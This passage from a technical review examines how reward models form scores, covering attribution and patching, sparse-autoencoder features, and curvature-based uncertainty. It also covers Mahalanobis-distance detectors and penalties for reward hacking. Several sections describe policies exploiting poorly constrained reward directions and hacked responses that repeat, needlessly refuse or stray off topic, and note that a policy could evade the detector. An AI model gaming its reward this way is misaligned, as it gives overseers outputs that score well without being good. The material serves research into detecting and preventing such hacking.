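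The two can disagree completely. Suppose the head is w = (1, 0) and the network has three components. The last one, C, reads the running total (p, q) and adds (4q − p, 0).

| Component | Adds for chosen | Adds for rejected | Attribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| B | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one 4. Attribution assigns none of this margin to A because A's output is perpendicular to w, but patching A removes the whole margin because C computes its output from A's. B's output points along w, yet patching B doesn't change the margin because C adds back exactly what is lost. Attribution and patching must agree for C, since no later component can respond to the change.

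Patching has weaknesses too. Inserting an output from one text into another may create a combination that no real text would produce, and the later layers may respond to it in ways they never would to a real text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the result can overshoot the difference between the two texts and recommends control tests that patch unrelated states. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching gives evidence of a contribution under one set-up, not a complete account of how a model works.

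### Where the score forms

*reward-lens*, which Mohammed Suhail Nadaf released in April 2026, applies both methods to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Nadaf used about 695 RewardBench pairs, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

For each pair of responses, the library computes the inner product of w with the running total at the scored token after every layer, as if the network stopped there. It then records the depth at which the gap between the two responses' scores first reaches half its final size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth across pairs, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

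| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Nadaf takes the Skywork figures as a sign of a single mechanism near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's wider spread to its prompt-dependent mixture of attribute scores. The spread could also come from the measurement. Because ArmoRM has no single head, the library uses the average of its 19 attribute vectors, and the final gaps along that average are tiny. When a final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it. Correctness has the smallest average gap (0.02, against 0.05 to 0.10 for the other qualities) and also the earliest and most variable depth.

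Skywork may distinguish good responses from bad ones before its last layers, despite its late figures, because later layers can rotate an earlier difference towards w.

Attributions were also large at the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten components with the largest attributions in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In the Skywork model, the top ten components were nearly the same whichever quality the pairs tested. The average overlap between the lists was 0.88, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM.

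### Six patched pairs

Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 sublayers takes about 30 minutes. Nadaf therefore patched only one pair per quality in each model, six in all, and left out verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the sublayers by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, then correlated the two rankings.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
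|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | 0.125 (p = 0.33) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.60) | 0.075 (p = 0.56) |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the correlations are negative, and three of those are significant at the 5% level. (The paper's caption gives these counts as three and two.) In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53. In the correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention sublayers in layers 9 to 14.

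Nadaf explains this by redundancy, saying that parallel paths make up for a late component if it fails, whereas nothing later can replace what the early layers supply. But this can't be true of the last MLP, which is in the position of component C in the example. Only the rescaling and the head come after it, so replacing its output at the scored token should change the reward by roughly its attribution of 5.60.

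A more likely reason is that the patch never reached the scored token. When two texts differ in length, the library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter one. If the rejected response is shorter, the final tokens of the chosen response, including the scored one, keep their own values. Patching the last MLP then can't change the reward, and patching other late components can change it only through the few attention sublayers after them. This alone would make early components look important and late ones unimportant.

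Attribution also covers only the scored token, while the patch replaces a component's output at every shared position. Replacing the first MLP's output throughout a response is close to replacing its words. If the patch simply made the chosen response resemble the rejected one, the reward should fall by about the gap between them, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. But it fell by 30.31, nearly five times as much, which suggests that the mixture was unlike any real text.

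So the experiment doesn't show how badly attribution misleads in these reward models. Attribution can mislead because the later layers are nonlinear, and Nadaf is right to warn against substituting one measure for the other. Repeating the test on many pairs of equal length, patching only at the scored token, would give a fairer comparison.

### Quality directions and concept doses

Nadaf also computed a direction for each of the four qualities. The cosines between them range from 0.534 to 0.917 in the Skywork model and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM, far above chance. If these directions resemble the difference vectors in ordinary comparisons, the theory of Razin and colleagues predicts that training on one quality should also raise margins on the others. Some of the similarity may come from other features the preferred texts share, such as tone or length.

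Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of texts, added between −2 and 2 times each direction to the representation, and measured the change in reward. The slope is the change in reward per unit added.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine with head | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine with average vector | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
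| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Adding α times a vector v to the final representation changes the reward by α (w · v), which is linear in α whether or not v is meaningful. This could explain why the reward in the Skywork model changes along an almost perfectly straight line, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the network represents these concepts as linear directions. The slopes fit this simpler explanation. Dividing each slope by its cosine gives a value between 2.82 and 2.95, as if the later layers had hardly responded to the addition. The intervention therefore provides little information beyond the cosines.

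Adding either the confidence direction or the hedging direction raises the Skywork reward by a similar amount, even though the two concepts are nearly opposite. The contrasting texts probably differ in something besides the named concept, as they did when Eldagla and colleagues found that repetition directions from two language models pointed opposite ways.

For direct tests on text, the library includes pairs of responses that differ mainly in one respect, such as a hedged and an authoritative version of the same answer. The Skywork model scored the confident, longer and more flattering versions lower, although adding the confidence, verbosity and agreement directions to its representations raised its reward. ArmoRM scored the confident version higher.

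Each of these comparisons uses only one to three pairs, and Nadaf warns that they are diagnostic rather than statistical. The library reports an effect size, which is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Two differences of −5 and −7 give an effect size of −4.2, while −5.9 and −6.1 give −42, although the average is the same. The repetition test has a single pair, so the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is infinite. Another measure correlates several kinds of misalignment across the same small sets, where two data points always give a correlation of 1 or −1 if both values change. Nadaf places no weight on its absolute values and recommends at least 30 pairs for each kind of bias.

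### Removing sparse features

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is meant to capture a single property, unlike a direction averaged from contrasting texts. Researchers can remove one feature by setting its strength to zero and then recompute the reward with the later layers.

Logan Riggs's LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early test of this kind on a reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 6 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's hh-rlhf comparisons. Riggs's collaborator Jannik Brinkmann trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers.

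Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken a lot of compute, so Riggs used the gradient of the reward to estimate each feature's effect. Unlike linear attribution, this estimate accounts for how later layers respond, at least for small changes. Riggs then removed the 300 most promising features one by one to measure their real effects, using the 2,000 comparisons with the largest reward gaps.

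One feature was active on "I don't know". In one example, removing it raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's reward didn't change, as the feature was inactive there. Other features lowered the reward for repeated text and for the punctuation in web addresses. Others raised it when the user and the assistant exchanged "Thank you" and "No problem!", or when the assistant said it had been wrong and the user was right.

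Riggs used these findings to write new texts. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably. Admitting a mistake raised the reward for correct answers to several factual questions. The model also scored made-up web addresses below an unrelated fact about Paris.

A commenter found a plausible source for that last preference in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 comparisons and only in the chosen response in 199. The counts for the phrase "I don't know" were closer, at 230 and 165.

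Text edits and feature removal have different weaknesses, so each can be used to check the other. An edit meant to shorten a response might also delete its final full stop, which would change a second feature. Removing a feature avoids that problem but may produce a representation that no text would. If both methods change the reward in the expected direction, the two results together support the explanation better than either would alone.

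The features still explained only part of the reward. Removing five features for web addresses didn't raise the score to that of the unrelated fact, and removing features for repetition closed only part of that gap. The autoencoders for later layers also reconstructed the representations less accurately and gave features that were harder to interpret, which matters because the head computes the score from the last layer. Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses and editing them would reveal the same biases. Riggs thought features could do better by isolating each effect, but didn't run the comparison.

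### A scalar head on sparse features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid the unexplained remainder by building the features into the reward model. They train this model, called SARM, in two stages.

First, they train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences. They use only the last token of each sentence, hoping to capture the meaning of whole sentences rather than individual words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and the encoder keeps only the 192 strongest for each representation.

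They then discard the network's upper half and attach a scalar head to the features. The encoder stays frozen while the lower layers and the head learn from Skywork's 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the head, the reward is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

At most 192 terms are non-zero, and they account for the whole score. No layers follow the features, so the contribution attributed to a feature is also the amount the reward would lose without it. In earlier layers, the two can still differ.

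SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's full-depth model trained on the same comparisons. About 70% of that improvement came from the ties domain, and SARM was less accurate on factuality and safety. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter model, trained on far more data, scored 83.8 in Puri and Prakash's tests.

The pretrained features help, since replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. But that version still beat ArmoRM's 66.5, so high accuracy is little evidence that the features mean what their labels suggest. The 2025 extended version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* includes smaller models that scored between 62.5 and 63.9 with dictionaries of very different sizes, so accuracy can't identify the right dictionary either.

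The extended version also gives evidence about how deep in the network preferences form. With a 28-layer Llama model, SARM scored 36.2 with features from layer 7, 62.5 from layer 14 and 62.9 from layer 28. The first 14 layers can therefore learn nearly everything this design needs. This weakens the case that a late rise along w reflects late recognition of quality, but it doesn't show that Skywork's own middle layers contain the same information, because the lower layers kept training.

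### Changing a feature's weight

A developer can adjust SARM by editing the head. Multiplying a feature's weight wᵢ by a constant c changes the reward by (c − 1)zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's strength. A feature with strength 500 and weight 0.0008 contributes 0.4, and tripling its weight raises the reward by 0.8. Responses where the feature is inactive keep the same score.

Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature, the one that most favoured the chosen responses in RM-Bench's safety pairs. They increased its influence and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose clearly for the chosen responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses.

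The formula guarantees some change wherever the feature is active, so the informative result is that a feature selected on one benchmark was active on the right responses in another. But Zhang and colleagues show only the reward distributions, not how many rankings changed or whether accuracy improved. Raising a safe response's score doesn't change its ranking against an unsafe alternative that already scored far lower.

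Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, obtained a similar result in a conventional reward model, where later layers could respond to the change. When they multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five, the average reward of the chosen responses rose by 1.04 across 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 across 20 chat pairs. So the feature can affect the score selectively, but the test again covers only one feature, and the averages don't give the change in margin.

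### Missing features and unreliable labels

SARM computes its score entirely from its features, but people can understand the score this way only if the features have accurate labels. Zhang and colleagues collected texts from RM-Bench that activate each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. Some features were rarely or never active on that benchmark, so they have no description, but a new prompt could activate several of them at once.

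The published labels do not always fit the features closely. One feature, labelled "Ethical considerations", was active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled "Derogatory and offensive", was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. The features for "Calculations and programming" and "General advice" share an example sentence about reusable code. The extended version acknowledges that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

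A direct test would be to give a person only the label and ask which unfamiliar texts should activate the feature. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Riggs came closer by writing new prompts from the labels. Some labels failed, and features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names didn't produce the expected changes in reward. Riggs suspects they respond to items in a list instead.

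Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o and people rate how relevant 500 features were to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. Because both had seen the same activating texts, this agreement shows that GPT-4o reads examples much as people do, but it doesn't show that the ratings hold for new text.

A label can also misstate a feature's role even when it identifies the right topic. The top-ranked feature in the same study was more active in chosen responses, which are usually the safer ones, yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature may respond to refusals and warnings that mention harm. A developer who trusted the description would lower the feature's weight, which might reduce the reward for refusing.

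Features can also separate good from bad responses for reasons specific to one dataset. *SparseRM* (2025) selected features of Gemma-2-9b-it that distinguish preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Four of the ten most prominent features concern whether a statement is correct. Another concerns joking and pranks. That feature may help identify false answers on TruthfulQA but would be little use for finding an error in a proof.

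## Curvature and distance from known data during policy training

Policy training changes representations on a far larger scale than manual edits such as patching and feature removal, because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. After many updates, the policy may write responses unlike any that labellers compared. If the head weights some direction incorrectly, the policy can gain reward by moving its responses in that direction without improving them. How much reward it can gain this way depends on how precisely the comparisons determined the head's weights and how far the new responses are from the ones labellers compared.

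### Three kinds of curvature

"Curvature" can describe the reward, the training loss or the set of representations.

The reward head is linear, so the reward doesn't curve in the final representation, and a given step changes it by the same amount wherever the step starts. The reward can curve as a function of an earlier layer's output, because the later layers are nonlinear.

The loss, as a function of the head's weights, forms a bowl that is steep in directions that many comparisons test and nearly flat in directions that few test.

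The set of representations might also be curved. Suppose texts that range from curt to long-winded lie along a half circle of radius 1. The two extremes are 2 units apart in a straight line but about 3.14 units apart along the arc. Principal component analysis would find two directions of variation, even though a single quantity determines each point's position. To detect such an arc, researchers would have to compare straight-line distances with distances along chains of neighbouring texts. The cosines, effective ranks and principal components that Puri and Prakash, Hong and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues computed can't detect this curvature, so it remains an open question whether language reward models have curved representations.

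A reward function can also be curved by design. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from behaviour instead of comparisons. They replace the inner product with a distance in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from any point. If φ lists the features of a situation and θ is a learned vector of the same length, the reward is −½D², where

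D = arcosh(√(1 + |θ|²) √(1 + |φ|²) − θ · φ)

Unlike with a linear reward, the effect of changing one feature in this design depends on the other features. The researchers tested the design on a grid world with coloured objects and on the paths of 26 visitors through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. Their most strongly curved version predicted the visitors' paths best, using 15 parameters compared with 1,601 for a neural network, though they held out only four paths for the test. Both tests concern movement through a space, so they don't show how a language reward model arranges texts.

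### How comparisons fix the head

For fixed representations, the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the head only through its inner products with the difference vectors, as Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, write it. If a comparison has the difference vector d and the model gives the labeller's choice the probability p = σ(w · d), differentiating its loss twice gives p(1 − p) ddᵀ, where ddᵀ is the matrix of all products of d's entries. The curvature of the whole loss is the sum

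H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns d into −d and p into 1 − p, which leaves H unchanged. For a given head, the curvature therefore depends on which responses the labellers compared, but not on which they preferred.

Suppose 100 pairs have the difference vector (1, 0), one pair has (0, 1), and the model gives p = 0.5 for all of them. The curvature is 100 × 0.25 = 25 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The inverse of H approximates the variance of the fitted weights, so the first weight has a variance of about 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2, and the second has a variance of about 4 and a standard error of 2. The approximation needs many comparisons to be accurate, and the second weight rests on one, so its figures are only a rough sign that the head is poorly known in that direction.

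The variance of a new pair's margin is d′ᵀ H⁻¹ d′, where d′ is its difference vector. The standard error is 0.2 for a pair that differs by (1, 0) and 4 for a pair that differs by (1, −2), so even a predicted margin of 3 for the second pair is weak evidence of which response is better.

Nika and colleagues use a related measure of coverage, which leaves out p(1 − p) and depends on the direction that the comparisons test least. They add a small constant to keep the measure finite. As that constant approaches zero, the measure approaches about 10 in the example. It would approach 1.4 if the 101 pairs were split evenly between the two directions. They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss of quality from learning a linear reward shrinks in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the data halves the loss. If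 the true reward isn't linear in the representation, a constant error remains however much data the developer collects, and the developer can't detect it from H.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes confident. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5. If the model reaches a margin of 5 on the 100 pairs along (1, 0), their combined curvature falls from 25 to 0.66, less than that of three pairs at a margin of 0, and the variance of the first weight rises from 0.04 to 1.5. The weight is now 5, with a standard error of 1.2, so there is little doubt that it is positive. But raising it from 4 to 6 lowers the average loss on these pairs only from 0.018 to 0.002, so the data only weakly constrain its exact size.

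Razin and colleagues' theorem covers the case where some head ranks every training pair correctly. In that case, margins grow without limit and this curvature falls towards zero, even as the head's direction converges. Curvature measured late in training can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about rankings.

### Cautious rewards and better comparisons

A policy can exploit the poorly known direction. Suppose the ideal head is (1, 0) but the fitted one is (1, 2), so the second weight is off by one standard error. If training moves the policy's responses from (3, 0) to (0, 3), their reward rises from 3 to 6 while their true quality falls from 3 to 0.

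One defence is to train the policy on the lowest reward that any plausible head would give, an approach called pessimistic reinforcement learning. For a linear head, that reward is

w · h − b √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h)

where b sets how far a plausible head may lie from the fitted one. With b = 1, the response at (3, 0) scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and the one at (0, 3) scores 6 − 6 = 0, so the policy has no reason to move. Xiaoying Zhang, Jean-François Ton and colleagues used last-layer representations in this way in 2024 to limit over-optimisation. Their approach is much cheaper than training several reward models and measuring how far they disagree, but it covers only uncertainty about the head. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed partly because their networks started from different pretraining runs, and the formula would miss that source of error.

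Developers can also reduce the uncertainty by collecting more comparisons, especially in directions where the variance is high. In the example, one more undecided pair along (0, 1) cuts the variance there from 4 to 2, while one more along (1, 0) cuts it only from 0.04 to 0.0396. The added precision helps only in directions that the policy moves in.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, pursue this aim by changing how the policy generates pairs for labelling. They use an implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), and don't compute last-layer uncertainty. They sample one response from a version of the policy that exaggerates its departures from the reference model, and the other from a version that partly or wholly undoes them. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reference model gives each 0.5, and β = 1. The exaggerated version then gives them 0.94 and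 0.06, and the other version gives each 0.5.

Feng and colleagues argue that under an idealised version of this scheme, comparisons are most informative in the directions that most affect the policy's objective. They report saving over 40% in labelling and computation in repeated rounds of DPO. The labels came from a released Skywork reward model, so the saving might differ with human labellers, who are less consistent.

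### From uncertainty to Mahalanobis distance

Under some strong assumptions, the head's uncertainty about a response is proportional to the response's Mahalanobis distance from familiar texts. Suppose both responses in every pair are independent draws from one distribution with covariance Σ, and the model is undecided about all n pairs. The average of ddᵀ is then 2Σ, so

H ≈ n × ¼ × 2Σ = (n/2) Σ

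With n comparisons, the standard error of the reward gap between the distribution's centroid and a response at Mahalanobis distance D is D√(2/n). For 10,000 comparisons and D = 15, this is only 0.21. But a policy can search for the direction in which the head overrates responses most. In a 128-dimensional space, the error in that direction is typically about 2.4 at the same distance.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a similar derivation to justify a penalty on Mahalanobis distance during policy training. They describe the penalty as theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. The equivalence requires a linear head, but their reward model computes the score with a small nonlinear network. It also requires the two responses in a pair to be independent, although both answer the same prompt.

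The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so differences between prompts cancel in their difference vector. Suppose that along some direction, representations have a variance of 99 between prompts and 1 among the responses to a single prompt. The derivation uses the total variance of 100, but the comparisons contain only a hundredth of the information that this implies. The head's standard error along that direction is therefore ten times larger than the derivation suggests. Mahalanobis distance treats a move of 10 units there as one standard deviation, so the penalty is too lenient where the comparisons contain the least information.

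### A compressed space for scoring

The reward model InfoRM uses a linear layer to convert the language model's final hidden state into a mean and a spread for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. It then draws a value for each coordinate from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and a small network turns these values into the reward.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge for the information in the coordinates. If a coordinate has mean m and standard deviation s for a given text, the charge is

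β × ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

where β sets the strength of compression. A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every text costs nothing, but it is pure noise. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 costs 0.23 if β is 0.1, so it must reduce the Bradley–Terry loss by more than that to be worth keeping.

This removes features that don't help to predict the labels, which Miao and colleagues describe as filtering out features irrelevant to preferences. A misleading feature can still survive if it predicts the labels. If labellers chose the longer response in most training pairs, for example, length would be useful enough to keep despite the penalty for retaining information. In practice, though, policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

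The researchers built reward models from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. InfoRM's accuracy was 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than the standard model's on RewardBench and 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, the two were usually about equal.

### Reward-hacked responses as outliers

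Miao and colleagues looked for over-optimisation, which they call reward hacking, by comparing each policy's responses from before and after reinforcement learning. They computed the centroid and covariance of the earlier responses in InfoRM's compressed space, then measured each later response's Mahalanobis distance D from that centroid.

GPT-4 separately labelled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, needlessly refused a harmless request or strayed far off topic. Across 15 datasets and all four language models, the researchers found that hacked responses were much farther from the known data than other responses from the same policy. In a comparison of distance measures on one model and dataset, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the two groups. They overlapped heavily in straight-line distance, and cosine distance was near zero for all responses.

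The detector assumes that the earlier responses follow a multidimensional bell curve. Squared distances from the centroid then follow a chi-squared distribution, and the detector flags any response farther out than 99% of that distribution. In 128 dimensions, a typical response is about 11.3 units from the centroid and the threshold is about 13.0. These figures are close because each distance combines small deviations across many coordinates. If every coordinate shifts by one standard deviation, the typical distance rises to 16 and the detector flags nearly every response, even though no single coordinate is unusual.

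During training with the standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first, then rose sharply when outliers appeared in plots of the compressed space. The researchers also used this share to decide when to stop training. On two datasets, a policy trained with the standard reward model and stopped early beat one trained with the usual penalty on changes in token probabilities. This is good evidence for the detector, because that policy's reward did not use InfoRM's space.

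The exact 1% false-alarm rate is less reliable. Real responses don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the researchers discard extreme starting responses before fitting one. They also apply a mapping intended to make hacked responses stand out more. The main evidence for the separation is a set of plotted distributions, which don't show how often the detector misses hacks or raises false alarms.

GPT-4's criteria also cover only some ways to exploit a reward model. A fluent, confident but false answer needn't be repetitive, evasive or off topic, so these labels can't show whether it would be an outlier.

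### Penalising distance

The penalty subtracts γD from each reward, where D is the response's distance from known data. The researchers recommend γ = 0.1, so a response with a reward of 5 at distance 30 scores 2, while one with a reward of 3.5 at distance 11 scores 2.4.

The usual alternative is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities diverge from the starting model's. It can penalise an unusual phrasing of a familiar answer. The distance penalty allows new wording as long as the compressed representation stays near the old cluster, but because it uses one cluster for all prompts, it may miss an ordinary-looking answer that doesn't address the prompt.

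The figures below compare the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty to two others, one trained with InfoRM alone and one trained with InfoRM plus a KL penalty. All three started from Llama2-7B, and GPT-4 judged their responses. The figures are percentages, and ties make up the rest.

| Test prompts | Wins against no penalty | Losses | Wins against KL penalty | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
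| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 | 24.2 | 57.0 | 13.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 | 27.6 | 40.6 | 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 | 16.3 | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 27.3 |

The distance penalty helps most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some over-optimisation. The distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is largest on helpfulness prompts. This fits the researchers' view that the KL penalty prevents hacking but also limits useful changes.

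GPT-4 supplied both these verdicts and the hacking labels, so any bias it has would affect both. Miao and colleagues also report that the share of outliers stays low when they apply the penalty, but this is less informative because the penalty directly trains the policy to avoid them. A policy could learn to stay inside the cluster and still exploit the reward model in a way that doesn't show up in the compressed space.

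### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Mahalanobis distance can penalize good responses because it measures only how unusual a response is. Suppose the starting model almost never checks its arithmetic, so its responses have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along a coordinate for checking. If a policy learns to check its work and moves 1 unit along this coordinate, it has moved 10 standard deviations. In 128 dimensions, that raises the typical distance from about 11.3 to about 15.1, so the detector would flag most of the policy's responses as hacked. With γ = 0.1, the policy would also lose about 0.4 points of reward, even though its responses had improved.

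The experiments don't show how often this happens. Responses that GPT-4 labeled normal stayed near the original cluster, but they came from policies that had started there. A better test would take excellent answers from human experts or a much stronger language model and measure their distances with the same centroid and covariance. If they were as far from the centroid as the hacked responses, the penalty would work mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

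The pattern may also depend on compression. In a standard reward model, Miao and colleagues found that the representations were more scattered and that outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking. They conclude that the detector and the penalty apply only to InfoRM. They base this on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which preserves nearby neighbours better than overall distances, so it is weak evidence against a distance-based test in the original space.

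Huo and colleagues benefited from using distance in an ordinary reward model when they discarded training samples far from their attribute centroids. They used straight-line distance and didn't label hacked responses, so their result shows that distance can help filter rewards but doesn't establish that outliers are hacks.

Compression also makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate. The matrix has 8,256 distinct entries in 128 dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096. With fewer than 4,096 responses, the larger matrix has no inverse, so Mahalanobis distance is undefined without some correction. Directions in which the sample happens to vary little can also dominate the distance. A representation's length can change for similarly uninformative reasons, and the spread in norms that Hong and colleagues measured would then also count as distance.

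### Sharing rewards among similar responses

The policy update can also use hidden states without identifying outliers. GraphAE, the method in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026), uses them to adjust the rewards of responses to the same prompt. It works with algorithms such as GRPO, which samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages each response.

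GraphAE first measures the distance between every two responses in the reward model's final layer, at the last token. It gives responses i and j the similarity

K_ij = exp(−distance² / 2s²)

where s is the median distance in the group. It then replaces the original rewards r with the values x that minimise

Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ K_ij (xᵢ − x_j)²

counting each pair once in the second sum. The first sum keeps the new rewards close to the old ones, and the second pulls similar responses towards the same reward.

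Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The first two are 10 units apart, with a similarity of 0.97, and each is 40 units from the third, with a similarity of 0.61. With λ = 1, the new rewards are 1.85, 1.29 and 0.86. GRPO's rescaling turns the old rewards into advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, and the new ones into 1.28, −0.11 and −1.16. The second response's advantage rises because it is similar to the first, which has the highest reward.

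In GraphAE, a response's similarity to the others depends on all 4,096 coordinates, so directions that the head ignores also affect it. Li and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model as Puri and Prakash, in which most of the distance between typical sound responses and typical harmful ones was perpendicular to the head. This perpendicular distance affects which responses share their rewards.

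The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies trained with three group-based algorithms. The uniform version moves every reward 30% of the way towards the group average.

| Policy and algorithm | Original rewards | Uniform smoothing | GraphAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 36.26 | 36.40 | 42.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 35.76 | 35.93 | 40.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLOO | 35.90 | 35.81 | 39.50 |
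| Llama-3-8B, GRPO | 34.85 | 34.91 | 37.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSPO | 36.47 | 36.51 | 37.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, RLOO | 34.23 | 34.31 | 36.13 |

Li and colleagues take the small effect of uniform smoothing as evidence that the gains don't come from smoothing in general. But uniform smoothing can't have any real effect with GRPO, because it multiplies every difference from the average by 0.7, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this out. The GRPO rows still suggest that differences of 0.1 points are noise and that GraphAE's gains are much larger.

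Their other controls are more useful. On Qwen with GRPO, a graph built from the rewards alone performed about as well as ordinary GRPO, while one built with the reward model's hidden states matched to the wrong responses did worse. A graph built from the policy's own hidden states gave a moderate gain, smaller than GraphAE's. The advantage of the reward model's states could come from its preference training or from its base model, which differs from the policy's. Repeating the test with hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reward training, would separate the two explanations.

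Unlike the distance penalty, GraphAE leaves the reward of an unusual response mostly unchanged. In a group of eight with λ = 1, a response whose distance from every other response is three times the median keeps about 93% of the weight on its own reward. An excellent answer unlike the others therefore keeps most of its advantage, and so does an isolated hack. If several responses exploit the same flaw, their high rewards reinforce one another.

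### Directions in the policy's own space

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also uses hidden states to correct policy updates, but takes them from the policy. The reward model, or an automatic check of mathematical answers, only determines which responses are better. The paper is therefore evidence about how a policy arranges its responses, not about the geometry of a reward model.

For every two responses to a prompt with different rewards, GEOALIGN takes the direction from the lower-scoring one's hidden state to the higher-scoring one's. These directions are scattered in the original space, so the method trains a small network to map them to a space where they line up. It averages the mapped directions, with more weight on pairs with a larger reward gap, and scores each pair by

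1 − cos(angle between the pair's direction and the average)

A response's total is the sum over all its pairs. When a total is unusually high, the method replaces the response with another one to the same prompt, and half the time it chooses the best one remaining. Zhou and colleagues report that the method gave better final performance and steadier training than four rival methods in both dialogue and mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

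The method assumes that better responses to different prompts lie in broadly the same direction, but this can fail, for example when one prompt needs a shorter answer and another needs a longer one. The small network may reduce such conflicts, but its input includes only the direction, not the prompt, so it may treat a legitimate exception as a bad reward.

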